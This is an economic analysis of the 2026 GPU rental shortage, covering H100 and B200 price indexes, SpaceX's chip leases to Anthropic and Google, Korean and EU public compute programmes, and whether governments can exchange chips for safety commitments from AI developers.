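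Demand for H100s was already firm or strengthening in late 2025, before server prices jumped in January. Memory costs and hoarding therefore seem to have worsened an existing shortage, though it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

### How far prices rose

Contract prices rose fastest in February and March. In April the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year H100 contracts rose by only five cents, to $2.40, although on-demand H100s were still sold out. As in 2023, the contract price stayed well below the level that would have eliminated the queue.

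The B200's price is harder to track. The investor Tunguz reported in April that it had risen on Ornn's index from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. The starting price looks too low, because it would have made a B200 cheaper than an H100 on a one-year contract while some customers were offering $14 for interruptible B200s on Amazon's cloud. Ornn's index may have been based on few completed rentals in early March, or on unusually cheap ones. The price did rise, but probably by less than the 114% these figures imply.

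TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) gives the next peak on the same index, $6.11 on 30 May. The table sets these figures beside others from the year:

| Chip and measure | Price per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- |
| H100, one-year contract, midpoint | $1.70 in October 2025; $1.78 in January 2026; $2.08 in February; $2.35 in March; $2.40 in April |
| H100, completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 in mid-October |
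| H200, Ornn's index | $2.03 in early March; $3.15 in April |
| B200, Ornn's index | $2.31 in early March; $4.95 in April; $6.11 on 30 May |
| B200, Silicon Data's index | $7.21 on 29 November |

The H200 prices come from subtracting the gap between the two chips, which Tunguz put at $0.28 in March and $1.80 in April. The gap grew more than sixfold because customers increasingly wanted Blackwell chips. By mid-October, EconoTimes' figure for completed H100 rentals was only moderately above the spring contract price, while a B200 cost at least twice as much as an H100. A government that owned H100s therefore gained less from the 2026 shortage than headlines about B200s suggest.

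Tunguz noticed that the B200's price jumped during or after every major model release since September 2025. One proposed reason is that GPT-5.5, which can read very long inputs, needs the larger memory of Blackwell chips. The pattern by itself is weak evidence that releases raise prices, because AI companies release models so often that a jump in almost any month would follow a release.

### Forecasts that were too low

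A forward curve gives today's prices for delivery on various future dates. In November 2025, Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would cost $3.91 an hour a year later. On 29 November 2026, the company's index was $7.21, 84% higher.

An error of that size is very costly for a government planning to rent chips. Suppose a ministry had decided in November 2025 to rent 5,000 B200s for 90 days a year later, and had budgeted from the curve. It would have set aside $42 million. At $7.21 the rental would have cost $78 million, so the budget would have covered only 49 days.

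Companies that own chips often want a guaranteed income to show their lenders, so they may accept a forward price below the market price they expect. This could explain some of the gap between $3.91 and $7.21, but surely not most of it.

By spring, the discount for long contracts had reversed for some buyers. When Silicon Data publicly launched its curve in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay more than the current rate to be sure of having chips later. This extra payment is a rationing premium for future supply.

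Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, made a similar mistake in June. The B200's price had slipped from its May peak of $6.11, and TechNews reported that traders thought it unlikely to reach a new high. At the start of December, the price was above $6.60 on all the main indexes, including Ornn's, even after several weeks of decline.

Stock-market investors had been sceptical as well. In early 2026, when SemiAnalysis could not find clusters for its clients, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their range for the previous six to twelve months. SemiAnalysis predicted that rents would keep rising and was right for most of the year. The next forecast will not necessarily be too low as well, but given this record, a ministry choosing between buying and renting should not rely much on a price forecast for the year in which its chips will arrive.

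### SpaceX rents out its chips

In May 2026 Anthropic rented chips from SpaceX, a quicker way to get them than the usual long contract with a neocloud. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. It had more chips in its Colossus data centres near Memphis than it needed for its own language model, Grok.

SpaceX disclosed the terms of its chip lease to Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June while SpaceX was still connecting capacity, and either side could end the lease on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the final prospectus, the lease covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and neither side could give notice in the first three months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

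A few weeks later Google signed a similar lease. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to the filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). The Next Web reports that Google called this bridge capacity, to meet fast-growing demand for its business AI service. Google has almost as much AI computing capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to Second Thoughts. If even Google could not meet its demand in time, smaller developers had little chance of avoiding the shortage by planning well.

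With 730 hours in a month, the two leases work out as follows:

| Tenant | Chips | Monthly payment | Implied price per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, terms of June 2026 | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | $5.27 |
| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | $11.46 |

Google appears to pay more than twice as much, but the chips are different. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, whose 220,000 or more chips include H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It was also due to get more GB200s in Colossus 2. If the 220,000 chips cost Anthropic $2.40 an hour each, the April price of a one-year H100 contract, it would be paying about $11.30 an hour for each of the other 105,000. This calculation is crude because Colossus 1 also contains some GB200s, but it suggests that the two tenants paid broadly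 similar prices for Blackwell chips.

Those prices were high. At the ratio of chips to megawatts used earlier, Nvidia's five-year contract with IREN comes to about $4.40 per GPU-hour. Google pays $7 more per GPU-hour, or some $570 million more a month across the whole lease. A large part of that difference is probably a rationing premium, but not all of it, because Google can also leave early and may have better chips. Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, said the shortage let SpaceX charge extra to customers who needed computing power immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

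The cost of construction is another way to judge the rent. Cape Fear Advisors put it at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year over five years, or $43 million to $57 million in total. At the top of HSBC's range for SpaceX's leases, $50 million per megawatt a year, one year's rent would roughly pay for the data centre and its chips, before running costs.

The right to leave after 90 days can help either side. SpaceX can threaten to take its chips back and ask for more if rents rise, and the tenant can leave or demand a discount if they fall. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier computing capacity was scarce.

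Anthropic's own filing shows that by October it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion renting computing power from SpaceX. The monthly bill would be about $3.1 billion once all the capacity was available in December. That is nearly two and a half times the June rate, and three months at the new rate would equal more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The filing doesn't include a comparable chip count, so the new hourly price is unknown. The earliest date for giving notice also moved, to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another.

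The leases quickly became a large business for SpaceX. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue almost tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5 billion in that quarter. Other owners of spare chips also became interested in leasing, and by July Meta was reportedly discussing a lease to Anthropic worth up to $10 billion over two years.

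These deals are the clearest evidence that the rationing premium was large for frontier developers in 2026. Suppliers earned it by offering more than 100,000 chips that the tenant could start using within weeks or months.

### The first signs of easing

SpaceX was also one of the first big providers to cut its rental prices. Parekh (2026), in the late-November newsletter post *AI*, reports that its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips fell from $15 or $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what large customers such as Google were already paying. Small customers had been paying roughly $4 an hour more, and this surcharge disappeared within weeks. Large customers normally get a discount even when chips are plentiful, so the disappearance of the surcharge suggests that SpaceX was in a hurry to find customers.

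SpaceX had more reason to cut prices quickly than a neocloud with five-year contracts, because most of SpaceX's leases are short and Nvidia's next generation of chips will arrive in large numbers in 2027. But the fall was not limited to SpaceX. Ornn's prices were down from their recent peaks by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200. Parekh dates the B300's decline from mid-October and the other two from early November. On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw the first signs of a broader cooling in prices.

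Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, which Parekh compares with a market rate of $6.53. That market rate is hard to believe, because an H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, and completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 in mid-October. If $6.53 reflects the posted prices of large clouds, $5 is not much of a bargain, and SpaceX may have to lower its price.

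Anthropic seems to be returning these chips because it is replacing old chips with new ones, not because it needs less computing power. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips would cost $183 million a month, while Anthropic's total monthly bill from SpaceX was due to rise by $1.85 billion between June and December. The return still adds a lot to the supply for everyone else, since 50,000 H200s are more than nine times as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

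The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Some of it probably comes from startups that rented more servers than they needed in the spring and now expect rents to fall. The Information reports that some of these startups were quietly trying to sublet their servers.

### The American rule on remote access

For years, despite the American export ban, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips abroad, sending their work over the internet to data centres in Southeast Asia. On 19 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in this way.

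Nvidia had started to restrict the practice earlier that month. According to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% for customers from outside China. Meanwhile, the price of a rack of B300s on the Chinese black market had risen to $2.8 million.

A data center operator in Malaysia that loses its Chinese customers has to find others. American companies can use its installed cluster where it is, at least for work that tolerates a short delay. Nvidia can also redirect chips meant for Southeast Asia to the United States. According to Parekh, SemiAnalysis expects the rule to increase American supply for this reason. The rule should therefore lower rental prices outside China and raise the price of whatever computing power Chinese companies can still get.

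The rule did not start the decline. Ornn's B300 price peaked a month before the rule came out, and its B200 and H200 prices peaked about two weeks before. Some landlords may have seen the restrictions coming and looked for new tenants early, but it seems more likely that the market was already softening and that the rule will add to the fall in 2027, when landlords look for customers for the displaced capacity.

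This was another case of a government changing access to chips without owning any. The rule could slightly improve the alternatives available to a developer in California, which would weaken the bargaining position of any government that offers chips on conditions. It worsens the alternatives for a developer in Beijing, so a Chinese city with a usable Blackwell cluster could now ask for more than it could a month earlier.

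### What remains scarce

Musk disputes that there is a general glut. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported Musk as saying that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast networking, but rising sharply for large clusters with it. The investor Gavin Baker said that companies looking for at least 1,024 chips could not find enough even when they offered more than November's prices.

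Musk and Baker both stand to gain from this claim. Musk's company is one of the largest suppliers in the rental market, and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. The claim is still plausible. The servers that startups sublet are scattered in small lots across many buildings, so they are of little use to a customer who needs one large cluster. Anthropic's growing payments to SpaceX also fit Musk's account better than a general surplus.

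Baker and Musk do not quite agree about where scarcity begins. According to Baker, the market is tight for a customer who wants 2,000 chips with fast networking, but Musk's comparison leaves unclear whether it is. Fast networking may matter more than the exact number of chips.

Baker also argued that training budgets will keep growing even if the final training run of each model becomes very cheap, because companies run so many experiments beforehand and AI systems can now help run more. There is some evidence that cheaper AI has so far increased demand for chips. According to Parekh, between late August and late November the price of Anthropic's tokens fell by 49% while B200 rents rose by 48%. Three months is a short period, and new models could have caused both changes, but customers clearly used enough extra tokens to keep the chips in use.

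How long the easing lasts will depend partly on deliveries in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that companies would ship 23.3 million AI chips that year, compared with 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. That would be a 43% increase over 2026, when an increase of about 61% did not prevent a shortage. The estimate counts all chips equally, so it understates growth in computing power if newer chips are much faster.

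*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identified 40 data centre sites in an advanced stage of construction that should add more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. It forecast a much larger total, while the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts. If the higher forecast is right, data centres may be ready before there are enough chips to fill them. Their owners would then compete for chips, and GPU rents could rise again.

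For now, the rationing premium is probably small for a startup that needs 100 chips but still substantial for a developer that needs 10,000 in one place.

### Turning compute into a commodity

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, observed that companies often have to sign long contracts to get large amounts of computing power, and that most academics and many startups cannot afford such contracts. It recommended developing a financial market for compute, with spot and forward trading like that in other commodities.

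Exchanges have since begun to design the products. ICE plans to offer futures on Ornn's prices, and regulators are still reviewing a proposal from NYMEX, a New York exchange best known for oil futures.

Suppose a startup expects to need a million B200-hours in June, and in January it buys futures for that quantity at $7 an hour. If the index is at $9 in June, the startup pays a cloud company $9 million to rent the chips but makes $2 million on the futures. If the index is at $5, it pays $5 million to rent the chips and loses $2 million on the futures. Its net cost is $7 million either way. The seller of the futures might be a neocloud that wants to protect itself against a fall in rents.

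This would also help with lending. SemiAnalysis notes that lenders lack tools to manage the risk of falling rents, so they rely on the credit of hyperscalers and other highly rated companies. A neocloud that could sell its future rents on an exchange might be able to borrow without such backing and build more clusters.

However, futures on an index usually settle in cash, so they protect the buyer against high prices but not against a sold-out market. In February 2026, a startup that had profited from a futures contract would still have been unable to get H100s. Shrinking the rationing premium requires a market in which the chips themselves trade easily at prices that move with demand.

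In such a market, a company that could wait until autumn would sell its place in the queue to one that needed machines sooner. Tenants would also have less reason to hoard idle machines, because they could be confident of renting others later, at some price. The queue would shorten, and higher prices would ration the machines instead.

Take the earlier offer of 10.8 million free GPU-hours at March 2026 prices, and suppose that an immediate start is worth an extra $20 million to the developer:

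| | Sold-out market | Liquid market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market rent per GPU-hour | $2.35 | $4.20 |
| Rent saved | $25.4 million | $45.4 million |
| Rationing premium (W) | $20 million | zero |
| Costliest condition the developer would accept | $45.4 million | $45.4 million |

The $4.20 price is chosen to leave the last row unchanged, and the real market price could be higher or lower. In the sold-out market, the government can use $25.4 million of public compute to obtain conditions worth up to $45.4 million, which it could not get for the same amount of cash. In the liquid market, it gives up $45.4 million of rent and could get the same conditions by paying cash. A government that succeeded in making compute an ordinary commodity would therefore lose the main bargaining advantage of owning it.

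A futures market for GPU-hours is still some way off, because GPU-hours can't be stored and are much less uniform than barrels of oil. An hour on one chip in Malaysia is no substitute for an hour on a thousand linked chips in Memphis. Electricity has similar problems with storage and location, but traders have created futures for it, so these problems don't rule out a futures market for GPU-hours.

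The split that Musk describes would cause more trouble. If a futures contract follows rentals of single servers, its price could fall while large clusters become more expensive. A frontier developer that had bought the futures for protection would then lose money on them and also pay more for its cluster. Standard contracts would work best for small rentals, where the rationing premium is already disappearing. Buyers who need thousands of linked chips will probably have to negotiate privately for longer, and a government that had those chips ready could still ask for something that money alone would not quickly buy.

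## Whether public chips gained bargaining value in 2026

South Korea's government had chips ready when the second shortage began. It had bought about 13,000 GPUs in 2025, when rents were still low, and began lending out the first few thousand in March 2026, as on-demand H100s were selling out. If scarcity gives governments that hold chips more bargaining power, South Korea's government should have gained some.

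### Korea lends its chips almost for free

The 2025 purchase cost ₩1.46 trillion, or about $1.1 billion at ₩1,350 to the dollar. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* reports that three Korean cloud companies house the machines and that the government planned to lend out 10,000 of the chips. Universities and research institutes pay nothing. Small companies pay 5% to 10% of the market price, or half that if their chief executive is under 40.

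The first call drew 514 applications for 13,712 GPUs, according to DigitalToday. The science ministry accepted 159 applications and gave 2,624 GPUs to universities, 1,288 to companies and 312 to research institutes. The shortage explains little of this demand, because applications closed on 28 January, when a one-year H100 contract still cost about $1.78 an hour, and free or nearly free chips attract applicants in any market.

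In April the ministry began taking rolling applications for leftover capacity. The official guide, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), lists a fee of ₩800,000 a month for a B200, or about 81 cents an hour. Ornn's index was $4.95 an hour that month. A small company could ask for up to 128 B200s, which would save it about $2.3 million in rent over six months. That is nearly six times the value of the largest award on Britain's Isambard-AI.

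The company's duties were modest. It had to report halfway through and at the end, answer a yearly survey for five years, and keep others from using the chips. Reviewers also considered how openly an applicant would release its results, but this was one of several items in a category worth 30 points out of 100, so an applicant with a closed model could still win.

A ban on commercial use probably reduced the public chips' bargaining value more than any other term of use. Users may train models and do research but may not run a service for customers. The government presumably doesn't want to subsidise one company's product against another's. However, much of the 2026 shortage came from coding agents and other products with paying customers, so the ban shut out the companies that were losing most by waiting. A startup with customers and no chips has a high rationing premium, but it would not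 give up anything for chips it could not use to serve those customers.

The guide also lets the operator take back chips that a project barely uses and offer them to busier projects. This threat should be effective in a shortage, but only 51.8% of 10,104 government chips were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reports that the ministry said it had allocated all the chips it bought and that researchers do not need them all the time. The 51.8% figure and the ministry's account could both be true if the figure measures how busy the chips were.

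Some idle time is normal in research, but the shortage does not seem to have made users more careful. Those who pay little or nothing have no reason to notice that rents have doubled. In a separate scheme, where the government rents chips from cloud companies and passes them on to users, 72% of the chips ran below half capacity in 2025 and 73% in 2026.

남 and 한 also mention a shortage of engineers who can keep a cluster busy. In a 2023 survey, Korean AI companies rated lack of staff a more serious problem than lack of computing power, at 4.25 against 3.62 on a five-point scale. The survey is old, but its result is consistent with the low use of the public chips. A laboratory that can't keep its current GPUs busy will not accept tough conditions to get more.

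### A contest with chips as the prize

The ministry gives out much larger blocks of chips through a contest to build Korea's best AI model. It launched the contest in June 2025, seeking a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen consortia applied and five won places.

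*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the ministry eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then added a startup, Motif Technologies, to fill a gap. All four teams delivered a new model for the second evaluation in August. Motif's model scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which the ministry said was the best result from outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif because it rated the model lower on practical use. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

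Each surviving team gets about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that an official at a briefing valued this at roughly ₩40 billion, or $30 million, per team. That comes to $6.76 per GPU-hour, close to the market price. At April's price, the first-half award was worth about $17 million. The government's offer to each team therefore rose in value by more than three-quarters, and a little over half of the increase came from higher rents.

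The ministry does not seem to have asked for more in return. Open release is a small demand on these teams, since LG and Upstage had already published model weights before the contest began. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the eliminated model the best open one from outside China, so openness was not enough for a team to keep its chips.

The teams must submit their models to the ministry's evaluation, which combines benchmarks, expert reviews and user tests. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. The evaluation is the closest the Korean programme comes to exchanging chips for testing, but the results decide who gets more chips, not whether a developer may release its model.

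Entering the contest also carried a risk that the ministry had not put in the terms, because losing in public can make a company look technically weak. A deputy minister later admitted that elimination had created a stigma. After Naver Cloud was eliminated, it did not compete for the vacant place. It could stay out because it runs its own data centres, including some that house the government's chips.

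By autumn the government was in more of a hurry than the developers. Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April had convinced officials that the 95% target was becoming unreachable. In October they announced a separate project to build a frontier model (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government plans to invest ₩4.7 trillion in equity, including ₩3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Companies that join must match the investment with private money.

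These terms are more demanding than those of the contest, which offered free chips. The companies helped to shape them, since the contestants told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require something like this project. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government is considering extra incentives for finalists that join.

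The older contest continues and is due to produce two finalists in February 2027. Each finalist may either join the frontier project or develop models for particular industries. The 1,000 chips that the ministry promised each finalist for 2027 therefore give it an alternative to the frontier project, which weakens the government's bargaining position on the equity deal. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that Korea needs both programmes, because companies would prefer a frontier model if one emerged. The frontier project is due to start in March 2027, so its terms are still untested.

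### Higher prices bought fewer chips

Korea bought again in 2026, at the height of the shortage. 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, gives the figures for both years:

| Purchase | Budget | Chips | Cost per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | about ₩1.5 trillion | about 13,000, mainly B200s and H200s | about $83,000 |
| 2026 | ₩2.08 trillion | 7,688 B300s and 2,016 Vera Rubins | about $159,000 |
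| 2027, frontier project (planned) | ₩3.9 trillion | 10,000 Vera Rubins | about $289,000 |

The ministry said that higher memory and storage prices had raised costs in 2026. The newer chips are also much better, so the table doesn't show that Korea got less computing power for its money. But the tender produced 9,704 GPUs, fewer than the additional 15,000 that President Lee Jae-myung had promised for 2026 in his November 2025 budget speech.

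An earlier Korean project suffered more from high prices. The government failed five times to find a supplier for the country's sixth national supercomputer as GPU prices rose, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supercom 6th Unit to Introduce 8,800 Latest NVIDIA GPUs*. It had to raise the project's budget from ₩293 billion in 2022 to ₩448 billion before two companies made competing bids. In 2026, the government responded to high prices by proposing to raise spending on AI computing from ₩2.08 trillion to ₩3.85 trillion in its draft budget for 2027.

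Most of the chips bought in 2026 will come into service too late for the shortage that made them expensive. The ministry chose the suppliers in June. In late October it offered the first 480 B300s free for a 43-day trial, with regular service to follow in 2027 (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원⋯NIPA "내년 정식 사업 추진"*). Builders broke ground only in August on a national computing centre for 15,000 chips (한, 2026, *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*).

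### Europe's gigafactories are still plans

The European Union lends computing power through EuroHPC, the body it and its member states use to buy supercomputers. EuroHPC's "AI Factories" combine these machines with technical help for companies. Startups and small companies can use them free for research and development. Under the calls that EuroHPC opened in 2025, beginners could get up to 5,000 GPU-hours, and more experienced users could get up to 50,000 through a fast route. Larger awards required a fuller review.

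At March 2026 contract prices, 50,000 free hours on a government-owned H100-class chip would save a company about $118,000. The shortage raised that figure from $85,000 the previous October. For the extra $33,000, a startup might agree to publish a case study, but it would hardly change its release plans.

JUPITER, in Germany, is EuroHPC's largest machine, with about 24,000 H100-class chips. It was still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking covers only systems whose owners submit a result, and companies often don't submit their AI clusters. A second, similarly ambitious machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

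The EU's answer to the commercial clusters is the "gigafactory", which the European Commission originally described as a site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In early 2025 the Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five. The formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 and covers up to seven sites at a total cost of €30 billion, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU and its members hope to provide more than €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion is committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

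Legal and funding hurdles probably explain more of the delay than chip prices do. The EU had to amend EuroHPC's regulation before it could fund gigafactories, and it depends on national governments for much of the public funding. Chip prices may still make the sites smaller. The budget per site has risen only from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion, while Korea's cost per chip almost doubled between its two purchases. At Korea's 2026 cost, €4.3 billion would buy around 30,000 chips, far short of the 100,000 originally planned. The comparison is rough because the Korean contracts may cover services that a gigafactory would pay for separately, but a 100,000-chip site now looks hard to afford.

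In November, EuroHPC's webinar notice, *EuroHPC AI Factories Calls* (2026), still listed gigafactories as future facilities. Even if the winning bidders signed contracts at the start of 2027 and built as fast as Britain built Isambard-AI, the gigafactories would not open until late 2028. The EU therefore had no large block of chips to offer a leading developer in 2026, whatever the market price.

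### Public clusters beside commercial leases

Companies have been pulling ahead of governments for years. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), studied about 500 large AI systems and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The sample covers only part of the world's capacity, but the direction is clear. The next table puts the public holdings beside the commercial deals of 2026:

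| Holding or lease | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 |
| South Korea's purchases of 2025 and 2026 together | about 22,700 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 |
| IndiaAI's pool, which private companies own | 38,231 |
| H200s that Anthropic is giving back to SpaceX | about 50,000 |
| Google's lease from SpaceX | about 110,000 |
| Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, as of June 2026 | about 325,000 |

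Anthropic is returning more than twice as many chips as the Korean government bought in two years. JPMorgan estimates that companies will have shipped about 26 million AI chips over those two years, so Korea bought fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Korea's share of world computing power is probably shrinking, despite its larger budgets. The 2026 purchase gave it about 75% more chips. If the new chips are on average twice as powerful as the old ones, Korea's computing power grew about two and a half times. Second Thoughts estimated that world capacity doubles every seven months, which would more than triple it in a year.

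Governments widen the gap by dividing their chips among many recipients. The average award in Korea's first distribution was 27 chips, and even a contest winner gets only about 1,000, less than 1% of the number in Google's lease. Spreading chips widely is a sensible way to support research, but it leaves no award large enough to interest a frontier developer.

No frontier developer is known to have taken public chips in 2026 in return for safety testing, open release or any other condition.

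### Six companies agreed to audits without getting chips

Meanwhile, the United States obtained safety commitments from the largest developers by other means. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

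There is no sign that the government offered public compute in return, and it had little that these companies would have wanted. Nvidia designs the chips, and SpaceX was renting out more than 400,000 of them to Anthropic and Google. The main American programme for sharing compute with researchers relies partly on donations from some of these companies.

The government could, however, hurt the companies by holding back their models. Kan and colleagues report that it temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and delayed two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 and Astra. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1%, as assumed earlier, a three-week delay would cost the company about $39 million in sales. A developer that fears another delay has good reason to accept an auditor. The companies may also have hoped that voluntary commitments would prevent stricter laws, and it is hard to know which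 motive mattered more.

The accord should not count for too much, because its conditions look easy to meet. The leading developers already had safety teams, and an auditor's fee is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Whether the companies have given up anything of substance will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and what happens if they object. Still, outside audits are closer to what safety advocates want than anything in the published terms of the Korean or European programmes, and the American government got them without lending any GPUs.

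### Where a few thousand chips can matter

Small public holdings can still be very valuable to people with no other way to get chips. Korean universities asked for 8,600 GPUs in the first call and received less than a third of that. Korea's ministry for small businesses lends another 264 B200s free to manufacturers and startups, according to the OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026). Many of these users could not have rented the same machines at market prices, so some of their work probably would not have happened without the programmes.

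Public chips can also matter to a developer just below the frontier. Motif has a small research staff and joined the Korean contest only in February, but by August it had a model that the ministry ranked tenth in the world. Much of the credit belongs to Motif's own skill, but the public chips may have saved it months of waiting or fundraising. A government could have asked Motif for a lot in return, such as an early safety test of each new model. The ministry instead asked for models useful to Korean industry, then withdrew the chips when it preferred the other teams' models.

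An older example is Mistral, now the best-known European AI developer. It released its first model in September 2023, during the H100 shortage, when it was only a few months old. *Mistral 7B*, the paper on that model, thanks the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, and the commercial provider CoreWeave. Mistral released the weights for anyone to use, but open release was already its strategy. By June 2025 it had announced its own cluster of 18,000 Nvidia chips. A government's chips may give it influence over a company like this for only a year or two.

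A frontier developer could also need a few thousand chips urgently, for example to keep a popular product running until a new data centre opens. No government is known to have met such a need in 2026, though it appears that one could have. If Korea had lent Anthropic all 7,848 of its B200s for 90 days in the second half of the year, Anthropic would have saved about $115 million in rent at the ministry's valuation. That is slightly more than the sales Anthropic would lose, on the earlier assumptions, by delaying a model for two months while government evaluators tested it. A rationing premium would have raised the loan's maximum value, perhaps to twice as much if Anthropic valued immediate access as highly as Google apparently did.

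Such a loan would have been small for Anthropic. Over 90 days, it would have saved the company about as much rent as it expects to pay SpaceX every 27 hours from December. A slightly larger commercial lease would have served Anthropic just as well whenever one was available. To make the offer, Korea would have had to take the chips from more than 200 projects and lift its ban on commercial use.

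## How a fall in capital markets would reach chip rents

A developer can turn down a government's chips as long as someone else will finance a cluster for it, and that financing increasingly comes from lenders. If lenders become cautious while customers still want AI, companies build fewer clusters and rents hold or even rise, but if customers cut back, tenants return chips to the market and rents fall. By December 2026 there was some evidence of both.

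### Who pays for an AI data centre

Hyperscalers have paid for most of the construction with their own cash. The Information reported in the autumn that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and their peers would invest about $700 billion in 2026. But they had also sold almost $160 billion of bonds that year. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects warnings about an AI bubble, quotes the Bank for International Settlements' explanation that AI spending by the five largest hyperscalers was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow.

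Neoclouds have much less cash, so they borrow against their chips and their customers' rental contracts. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that lenders usually want a five-year "take-or-pay" contract, under which a highly rated tenant pays whether or not it uses the chips. A new neocloud has to line up a loan, a tenant and a building at about the same time, and each partner wants the other two to commit first.

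The interest rate depends mainly on who has promised to pay. The table combines figures from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, with a loan described by Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*:

| Borrower | What the lender relies on | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lambda, October 2026 | Contracts with two highly rated customers | 6.78% |
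| CoreWeave, March 2026 | Meta's contract | 7% |
| SpaceX, December 2026 | SpaceX's own credit | 8.28% |
| CoreWeave, two more recent chip loans | CoreWeave's guarantee | 9% and 11% |
| CoreWeave, July 2023 | CoreWeave's guarantee | 15% |
| Fermi, a power and data-centre developer | Power equipment at a site with no firm tenant | 12.3% to 16.9% |

Companies that build data centers often raise money by selling bonds. By autumn 2026, investors had bought about $55 billion of high-yield AI bonds that year, according to The Information.

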